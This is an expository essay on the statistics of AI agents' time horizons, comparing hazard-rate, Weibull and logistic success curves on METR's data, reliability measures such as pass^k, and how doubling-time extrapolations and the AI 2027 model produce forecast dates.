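The 50 percent horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, in the same sense as the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is the formula for independent steps, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps, so the result is the same whether an hour of work consists of six subtasks or sixty.

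The horizon at any success rate *q* is *h* ln(*q*)/ln(0.5), where *h* is the half-life. At 80 percent it is about a third of the half-life, at 90 percent about a seventh and at 99 percent about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives 19 minutes at 80 percent. METR's logistic curve gave 15 minutes, and the difference is well within the uncertainty.

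Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon does, and that each additional nine of reliability (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) takes about two more years.

The people METR timed did not fit the constant-hazard formula. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the formula predicts a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

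### Letting the hazard change

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape *κ*:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>(*t*/*h*)<sup>*κ*</sup></sup>

With *κ* = 1, this is Ord's half-life. The hazard falls as *t* grows if *κ* is below 1, as for newborn animals that have survived their first days, and rises if *κ* is above 1, as for machine parts that wear out. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost every task.

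The result changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, and he put the typical shape parameter at about 0.6. For a given 50 percent horizon, this means agents succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour. A slope of 0.8 is typical of recent models under METR's logistic curve.

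| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 min | 9 min | 52 s | 6% |
| Logistic, slope 0.8 | 11 min | 4 min | 12 s | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 12 min | 4 min | 9 s | 16% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 min | 3 min | 3 s | 20% |

All four curves agree exactly at one hour, but their 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of about two and their 99 percent horizons by a factor of 17.

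METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve did better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven, while the logistic did slightly better in a joint analysis of all the models. On the Project Euler problems, Holmes and Schmitt found that exponential and logistic curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The curves nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success, where most of the information lies. At 99 percent, according to Ord, the fitted Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, a wider gap than the table's round parameters produce. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

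### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Hamilton and Ord both read the falling hazard as a description of what happens during a task. Hamilton concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. METR's success curves can't show this, because METR fitted them to whole runs that passed or failed, with no record of when an agent went wrong. The hazard at minute 60 comes from comparing one-hour tasks with shorter ones, which may differ in more than length.

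Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and its chance is 10 percent per hour. Within each task, the chance of failure per hour is constant. Average success is 50 percent on one-hour tasks, 41 percent on two-hour tasks and 36.5 percent on three-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these averages would imply that the agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in the first hour, 18 percent in the second if it gets that far, and 11 percent in the third. The chance of failure appears to decline because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at every length, so its successes on longer tasks are almost all on easy ones. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

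Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much the curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty *Z* that multiplies the agent's hazard throughout the task. Statisticians call such a multiplier a frailty, a term from research on why some people die younger than others. The probability of passing a task of length *t* is

*p* = exp[−*Z* (*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

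Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* is the shape of the hazard within a single task. The value of *k* can differ from *κ*, the shape of the curve across tasks.

Zhao proved that any *k* of at least *β* can produce a logistic success curve with slope *β* across tasks, given a suitable spread of difficulties. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within each task could fall gently (*k* = 0.8), stay constant (*k* = 1) or rise steeply (*k* = 2), and the success curve would be identical. A Weibull fit has the same limitation, so a *κ* of 0.6 shows only that *k* is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a *κ* of 0.53, which looks like a strongly declining hazard.

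### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times helps, because the difficulty stays the same while luck varies. If two runs of a task are independent, the probability that both succeed is

*p*<sup>2</sup> = exp[−2*Z* (*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>] = exp[−*Z* (2<sup>1/*k*</sup> *t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

The right-hand side is the probability of passing once on an equally difficult task that is 2<sup>1/*k*</sup> times as long. If an agent passes one-hour tasks half the time, it will pass both of two runs half the time on 30-minute tasks if the hazard is constant, 25-minute tasks if *k* is 0.8, and 42-minute tasks if *k* is 2. The distance between the one-run and two-run curves therefore determines *k*. Zhao estimates 1/*k*, which is above 1 for a falling hazard and below 1 for a rising one.

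Close agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. It means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and mixing such tasks makes the average curve much flatter than the curve for any one of them. For the average to fall as fast as it does, success on each task has to fall steeply with length.

Zhao applied this to METR's two published sets of runs, one from the original suite and one from the enlarged suite. None of the 626 confidence intervals that used all pairs of runs lay entirely above 1, nor did any of the 43 that used only runs started in different batches or on different days. So there is no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks, though this is weaker than evidence that it does not decline. Many of the intervals also come from the same runs analysed in slightly different ways.

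For the strongest models (50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table counts these models, out of those for which Zhao could compute a usable interval.

| Data used | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
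| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no usable interval | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5, the estimate of 1/*k* from different batches was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) in the original suite and 0.45 (interval 0.23 to 0.82) in the enlarged one.

The result for the enlarged suite depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao separately analysed tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times, no strong model had an interval below 1 in either group. The smaller samples may explain part of this, but the typical estimate across all models also moved closer to 1. Zhao suggests errors in the human times and differences between the two groups of tasks as possible causes, but could not confirm either.

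The calculation also requires independent runs. Runs launched together may share a technical fault, which makes them agree more often and biases the result towards a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the effect of faults confined to one batch. The model also assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length. The reported intervals do not account for the number of models tested.

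Even if all of this holds, interpreting *k* as describing the hazard within a task assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't test this because it doesn't include any task in two lengths. A *k* above 1 could mean that a task's difficulty for AI models grows faster than the time it takes humans. The running-sum experiment varied the length of a single task, and accuracy fell as the run went on, but adding up numbers is very different from software engineering. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths and running agents on each version repeatedly.

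The value of *k* matters to anyone who knows how often an agent succeeds at a particular job and wants to give it a longer version. In Zhao's model, doubling the length turns a success probability *p* into *p* raised to the power 2<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would succeed 85 percent of the time at twice the length if *k* is 0.6, 81 percent if the hazard is constant (*k* = 1), and 66 percent if *k* is 2. METR's average curve can't show which value is right, because it compares different tasks.

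### A typical task or a random one

Differences in difficulty also make "80 percent success" ambiguous. Moss (2026) distinguishes two horizons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance on a randomly drawn task of that length, and is the relevant one for someone who doesn't know in advance how hard a task will be. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an average over all tasks of a given length, so it gives the marginal horizon.

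Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Half of the one-hour tasks are easier, with eight times those odds, and half are harder, with one-eighth those odds. The agent succeeds on 97 percent of the easier tasks and 33 percent of the harder ones, for an average of 65 percent. The average is below 80 percent because success can't exceed 100 percent, so the success rate rises only 17 percentage points on the easier tasks but falls 47 on the harder ones. If the agent instead has a 50 percent chance on the task of average difficulty, the gains and losses cancel, and the two horizons are the same.

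Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's data and found that the 80 percent horizon for a typical task was about ten times the horizon for a randomly chosen task (the marginal horizon). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap was wider, at 21.1 minutes versus 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes for that model. Moss concluded that METR was in effect reporting horizons for typical tasks and so overstated what models could do at 80 percent reliability by roughly a factor of ten.

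In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR objected that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so hard one-hour tasks lower the curve at one hour just as they lower average success. Alexander Barry, the statistician behind METR's tests of alternative curves, agreed that the slope already reflects the spread of difficulty. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but said the figure doesn't clearly correspond to either definition.

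Moss's and Barry's estimates of the marginal 80 percent horizon still differed widely. For a model he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and marginal horizon of about 5 minutes with METR's 42 minutes. Barry's own Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition, gave 80 percent horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. If that factor applies to Opus 4.5, Barry's estimate would be about 84 minutes, compared with Moss's 5, although both analyses used the same kind of data.

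According to Barry, the likely explanation is that Moss's model uses a single spread of difficulty for all tasks. A 30-minute task estimated at three hours looks surprisingly easy for its length, and a task with the opposite error looks surprisingly hard. These errors make the spread too wide and the marginal horizon too short. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately and defined the horizon only for tasks that people had completed. Moss agreed that this could account for the difference. The tenfold gap is therefore probably too large, although the distinction behind it is sound.

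METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also suggests that METR's 80 percent horizons are too short. Most of the alternative curves raised them for recent models, by up to 100 percent. When Barry removed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Correcting for errors in the human times might raise 80 percent horizons by about another 20 percent, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

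These shifts are large because METR can't estimate the upper and lower parts of its two-parameter curve separately. As METR explains, a model that gets better at tasks it passes 20 percent of the time can get a shorter 80 percent horizon. Success on the hard tasks flattens the whole curve, even though the model does no worse on the easy ones.

### Succeeding every time

Reliability can also mean doing the same task correctly every time. The usual measure, which comes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is pass<sup>*k*</sup>, the probability that all of *k* runs of a task succeed. Here *k* is the number of runs, not the shape parameter. Pass<sup>*k*</sup> is easily confused with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which rises with *k* while pass<sup>*k*</sup> falls. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability report a substantial gap between the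 two measures for every model.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimate for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs. It is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

[*c*(*c* − 1)…(*c* − *k* + 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1)]

With six successes in eight runs, pass<sup>2</sup> is (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or 54 percent, and pass<sup>4</sup> is 21 percent. The formula is valid only if earlier runs don't affect later ones, for example by altering a database.

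The chance of passing all *k* runs, averaged over many tasks, can be much higher than the average success rate raised to the power *k*. GPT-5's average on tasks of around two hours was about 50 percent, and 50 percent to the fourth power is 6 percent. But it always solved a third of those tasks and had mixed results on another third. If its chance on each of the mixed tasks was one half, it would pass all four runs on one in sixteen of them, which brings the total to 35 percent of all the tasks. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose this gap as a warning sign. When pass<sup>*k*</sup> is far above the *k*th power of the single-run rate, repeated runs share something, such as the difficulty of the task, and an analyst shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

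In a preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured how this affects time horizons in METR's data. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon in the original suite and 2.39 times shorter in the enlarged one. Under Ord's half-life model, with equally difficult tasks, it would have been four times shorter.

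For an agent with a one-hour horizon, dividing by 2.33 or 2.39 gives a task length of about 25 minutes. If the agent instead has to complete four different tasks chosen at random, it needs an 84 percent success rate on each to have an even chance of completing all four. The logistic curve with slope 0.8 gives that rate for tasks of 7 or 8 minutes. A company that uses an agent for the same few jobs every day can find out by trial which ones it handles consistently, but a company that gives it new work each time has to plan around 7 or 8 minutes.

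### Data for 99 percent

METR's suite has too few tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon for any model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao's logistic fit has a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and a slope of 0.61. Extending that curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of 20 seconds, while a constant hazard model with the same 50 percent horizon gives almost 10 minutes. The suite's very short single-step questions can't show which estimate is closer, because they provide little evidence of how often an agent makes mistakes during real work.

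METR estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole current suite contains. The number is so high because an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score would only just support a claim of more than 99 percent. Repeating a smaller set of tasks is a poor substitute, because most of an agent's runs on a given task end the same way. The tasks have to be diverse because similar tasks might leave out the kind that the agent fails in actual use. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the logistic curve from the Weibull at still higher reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

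The tasks also need to be almost free of faults, such as ambiguous instructions or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. According to METR, far less than 1 percent of tasks can be faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks in every length band were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score only 98 percent in each band, and its estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

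## From measured horizons to future dates

Forecasters mostly extrapolate the 50 percent horizon, because METR can estimate it for models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They fit a line to past horizons, extend it, and read off the date when it reaches a chosen task length.

### A line through the logarithms

METR took the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and fitted a straight line against release dates. It used ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, the equation is

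log<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *a* + *b* *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the horizon of model *i*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is its release date and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is its distance from the line. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. For models from 2019 to early 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 171 to 249.

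The line's forecast for a new model released on date *x*<sub>0</sub> is *a* + *b* *x*<sub>0</sub>. The textbook 95 percent prediction interval adds and subtracts

*t* *s* √[1 + 1/*n* + (*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x̄*)²]

where *n* is the number of models, *x̄* is their average release date and *s* is their typical distance from the line. The multiplier *t* is about 2.2 for 13 models and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter around the line, and 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term covers uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the average date. A confidence interval for the trend line itself uses the same formula without the 1.

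Suppose 13 models came out over three years, one every three months, and their horizons are typically half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) from the line. The table gives both intervals as a factor in each direction.

| Lead time after the latest model | Trend line | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 3.5 | 4.4 |

At short lead times, most of the uncertainty about a new model comes from its own scatter around the trend, and no amount of past data would bring the factor below about 2. At long lead times, uncertainty in the slope matters more and the two intervals become more similar. To convert a factor into an error in dates, a forecaster expresses it as a number of doublings and multiplies by the doubling time. A factor of 3.1 is 1.6 doublings, or six and a half months if horizons double every four months.

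METR computed the shaded band on its 2025 chart by resampling tasks and runs. The band is an interval for the trend line, so new models can fall outside it without contradicting the trend.

### What the formula ignores

The formula treats the models' distances from the line as independent. Part of each distance is measurement error, which *s* already includes to the extent that it is independent across models. But METR tests all models on the same tasks, so unusually easy tasks lengthen every horizon together. The points still lie close to a line, so the formula does not reflect this shared error. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, so METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

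An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time, or 13 doublings. If METR rated the longest tasks at twice their true length and the shortest correctly, one of those 13 doublings would be false. That would hardly affect a trend fitted since 2019, but it would matter much more in a fit to recent models, whose time horizons differ by only a few doublings. METR's clarifying note credits this concern to Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

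The choice of models also affects the forecast. The fit uses frontier models, so its interval applies to the next frontier model and is too high for an ordinary release. Models whose horizons are overestimated by chance are also more likely to look like records, which pushes a line through record-setters upwards. Some fits then remove models because their measured horizons are long, which tends to flatten the line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software, followed METR's rule and left out models with horizons above 16 hours, for the sensible reason that measurements in that range are unreliable.

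All of this assumes that the trend continues. In 2025, METR estimated when models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, by simulating 10,000 random variations in the tasks, runs, models, human times and details of the fit. The central estimate was late 2029, with an 80 percent interval from late 2028 to early 2031. METR warned that this range covered only uncertainty about the past trend, and that most of its uncertainty about the future came from possible changes in the growth rate and from differences between its tasks and real work.

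METR gave reasons why progress could speed up or slow down. Training models to take long series of actions could keep speeding up progress, or it could give a one-time boost. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and developers may be unable to keep increasing it that fast. But AI systems with horizons of tens of hours might take over a substantial part of AI research and shorten later doubling times.

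### Which years to fit

A forecaster who suspects that the trend has changed can drop the older models, but this makes the estimated slope less precise. If models appear at a steady rate, halving the period halves both the number of models and the spread of their dates, which raises the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2.8.

METR ran into this problem in its first analysis, which covered nine models from 2023 and 2024. Horizons doubled about every six months in the full set but about every three months among the 2024 models alone, so METR judged that no extrapolation would be robust. It then wrote the 66 very short tasks in its suite to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which extended the record back to 2019. The longer record gave a doubling time of 212 days, close to the 191 days METR found for 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks.

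By January 2026, the choice of period made a larger difference. METR's table from that month gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The next table applies these doubling times to Opus 4.6, starting from its estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. The last two columns show the results if the true horizon was half or twice the estimate.

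| Models used | Doubling time | Wait from 12 h | Wait from 6 h | Wait from 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | 31 months | 18 months |

Starting from 12 hours, the estimated dates are January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. A factor-of-two error in the starting point adds or removes one doubling time, and the choice of years used to calculate the doubling time changes the wait by more than a factor of two. The real waits are probably somewhat longer than those in the table, because METR calculated these doubling times before its March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons and so made the trend less steep.

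The doubling time matters more when the target is further away. In 2025, METR started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, eight doublings short of 167 hours, which meant a wait of 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving the starting horizon would have added 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would have added 4.8. Only 3.8 doublings now remain, so the starting point matters more than it did, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is unusually imprecise. Its confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies a wait of 6 to 21 months at 131 days per doubling. Forecasters can rely less on this one estimate by starting from the fitted line, which averages the errors of many models, but a recent speed-up may make that starting point too low.

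Malo and colleagues extended the fitted line and bootstrapped over models. Their fit to data since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches 167 hours in September 2027, with a 90 percent range from April 2027 to February 2028. Their fit to data since 2019 reaches 167 hours in November 2028, nine months after that range ends. For a given starting year, the bootstrap measures how much the date depends on which models are in the fit. It doesn't cover the choice of starting year or METR's choice of tasks, as Malo and colleagues acknowledge.

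A reasonable forecast gives some weight to trends fitted to several periods. Choosing the period with the narrowest interval is unreliable, because the longest period usually has the narrowest interval even if the trend has changed. METR suggested a change-point analysis, which tests whether two lines with a break between them fit significantly better than one. But even a clear break in the past wouldn't show how long the new pace will last.

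### What a horizon of a month would mean

METR chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees often start to produce value after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. But METR's scale measures how long tasks take people who are new to them. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer work, a month of an experienced maintainer's time would be 5 to 18 months on METR's scale. Reaching that horizon would take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings, or 10 to 18 more months at 131 days per doubling.

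Month-long projects also usually involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. METR notes that its suite includes no repeated exchanges with a human, so we can't tell from the data whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. Different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks to the suite could produce quite different trends.

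The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses doubt that the extrapolation is useful at all for predicting transformative AI. METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring. The essay argues that developers can train models on exactly this kind of task, so progress on these tasks may reveal little about when AI will make discoveries for which nobody can write a scoring program in advance.

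In the comments, a co-author of the METR paper pointed to its results on messier tasks. METR had rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both messier and tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This is useful evidence for the slope, but only over a limited range of messiness. No task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so it is an assumption that the trend holds for that kind of work.

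### Exponential growth and its alternatives

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves for the horizon itself, and both fitted poorly. It rejected more flexible curves because the exponential already explained at least 96 percent of the variation among 11 models, so extra parameters would mostly fit noise. That is a good reason to use the exponential to describe past growth, but it gives little assurance about the future. As METR points out, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so we can't tell from that part when growth will level off.

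Moss tested how much the shape matters in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the same analysis that separated typical from randomly drawn tasks. His item-response model gives each AI model an ability, which depends on its release date through one of four curves:

- The linear curve has two parameters and corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon.
- The quadratic curve adds a third parameter, which lets growth accelerate.
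- The power-law curve also has three parameters and can either accelerate or slow down.
- The saturating curve has four parameters and levels off at a ceiling.

Moss compared the models by how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about six points, which he treats as equally good, and their probabilities were almost equally well calibrated. Their predicted dates for the 50 percent horizon reaching one month and 125 years differ much more.

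| Curve | One month, mean | One month, 95% credible interval | 125 years, mean | 125 years, 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

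Moss calculated each interval on the assumption that its curve is right. He considers the intervals too narrow even under that assumption, because he treated the human times as exactly known.

Moss's linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as Malo and colleagues' 129 days, yet it reaches a one-month horizon a year later than theirs. If Moss's month is a calendar month of 720 hours, it is 2.1 doublings longer than METR's working month of 167 hours, which would explain about nine months of the difference. Dates from different forecasts are comparable only when their targets are in the same units.

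In the comments, Kwa objected that the main analysis used only models from METR's newer dataset. He guessed that a linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, differing by at most about three points. The older data also showed a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss did not fit two lines with a break between them. That might have described the data better, but it would have raised the question of whether there were further breaks.

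### Averaging over shapes

A forecaster who doesn't know the right curve can average over them. If *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability that curve *k* is right, and *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*T*) is the chance under that curve of reaching the target by date *T*, the overall chance is

*P*(*T*) = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*T*)

The linear curve gives about a 2.5 percent chance of reaching Moss's one-month target by March 2028, since its 95 percent interval begins there. The quadratic curve gives roughly 80 percent, judging by its mean and interval. Weighting the quadratic curve at 80 percent and the linear at 20 percent gives an overall chance of about 65 percent. Reversing the weights gives 18 percent. If the saturating curve gets a weight of a quarter, the overall chance cannot exceed about 75 percent, however long the lead time.

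The data would normally help set the weights, because in Bayesian statistics a curve gains weight in proportion to how well it predicted the observations. When all the curves predict them equally well, the weights stay about where the forecaster put them. As Moss puts it, "Your priors rule here." He also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date, and METR's data did not move his prior for that date at all. Averaging the curves is still better than choosing one, because the range then reflects their disagreement. But the resulting percentages partly reflect the forecaster's opinion about the curves' shapes, so readers need to see the weights to judge the percentages.

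Some arguments about the weights don't depend on the fit. Both METR and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential if AI comes to surpass people at tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. The argument depends on measuring task length by the time people take, because on a scale of intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, some tasks would always remain out of reach. Even on the human scale, the argument doesn't determine when the acceleration starts, which matters for a forecast of the next few years.

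### One parameter for acceleration

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project describes how its models represent acceleration. If the next doubling requires an amount *τ* of progress, the one after requires *dτ*, the third *d*²*τ*, and so on. The total for *n* doublings is

*τ* (1 − *d*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *d*)

The number *d* is the doubling difficulty growth factor. Growth is exponential if *d* is 1, faster than exponential if *d* is below 1, and slower if above 1. The group measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For a rough calculation, one can assume that effective compute grows at a steady rate and treat *τ* as a time.

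The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and a first doubling that takes 131 days. Its distant target is 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, because Moss cites 125 years as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| *d* | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 125 working years | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 21 months | 2027 |
| 0.9 | 14 months | 34 months | 2028 |
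| 0.92 | 15 months | 38 months | 2029 |
| 1 | 16 months | 62 months | 2031 |
| 1.1 | 19 months | 126 months | 2036 |

For the nearer target, the waits differ by at most seven months across all the values of *d*, about the same as the difference between halving and doubling the starting horizon. For the distant target, the longest wait is six times the shortest, because the formula applies *d* again at every doubling, 14 times in all. This is how the same parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the group's newer and more detailed model, as METR reports. Past horizons do little to narrow *d*, since a value of 0.92 is hard to tell from 1 over a few noisy doublings.

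The AI Futures Project relies instead on its judgment that later doublings of the time horizon should be easier. The group argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long task to another. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He found the formula too aggressive at short horizons compared with his own estimates, but kept it because he had no better function that was similarly simple.

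### How a simulation produces dates

The AI Futures Project's model of April 2025 forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's 80 percent horizon. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the main inputs:

- the current doubling time
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need
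- the further time needed to make it fast and cheap enough
- the extent to which AI would speed up AI research along the way

They also gave a 45 percent chance to accelerating growth, 45 percent to exponential growth and 10 percent to slowing growth.

The program draws a growth shape and one value from each distribution, then calculates how much progress is needed to reach the required horizon. It adds up progress day by day, with each day bringing more than the last because the improving simulated AI speeds up research. When the total reaches the amount needed, the program records the date and starts again with new draws. After thousands of runs, the share of recorded dates before the end of 2027 is the forecast probability of reaching the horizon by then, and the middle date is the median forecast.

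METR's 2025 simulation randomly varied measured data, while this one draws mostly from the forecasters' beliefs. Its ranges are therefore credible intervals and can be no better than those beliefs. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years, but a colleague set it at a month and a half. These estimates differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take more than two years at a constant doubling time of four and a half months. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about any input that the forecasters hold fixed.

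### titotal's criticism and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that every run fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, and every run with accelerating growth fixed *d* at 0.9. With *d* below 1, infinitely many doublings require only a finite amount of total progress, *τ*/(1 − *d*). This amount doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a run that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one that started at 15 minutes.

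The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as models improve, a much weaker model must still have slower, harder doublings ahead of it. This answers the paradox, but it also links *τ*, *d* and the starting horizon. A simulation that draws them independently will include combinations that the theory behind it rules out.

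titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many trajectories fit, months before Moss found the same with a more formal method. It defended its weight on acceleration with the arguments about infinite horizons and planning skills, and said that the weight should have been higher than 45 percent.

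Another objection led to the correction of a programming error. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave speed multipliers below 1, implying that AI had slowed down AI research in the past. Lifland estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. The program interpolated between these numbers on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the amount above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The error made the simulated research speed up far too early.

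Fixing this error alone delayed the median by about nine months. The fix and other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The accelerating curve also matched past horizons much better after the fix, although the group admits this was luck, because it had not checked the model against the past before publishing.

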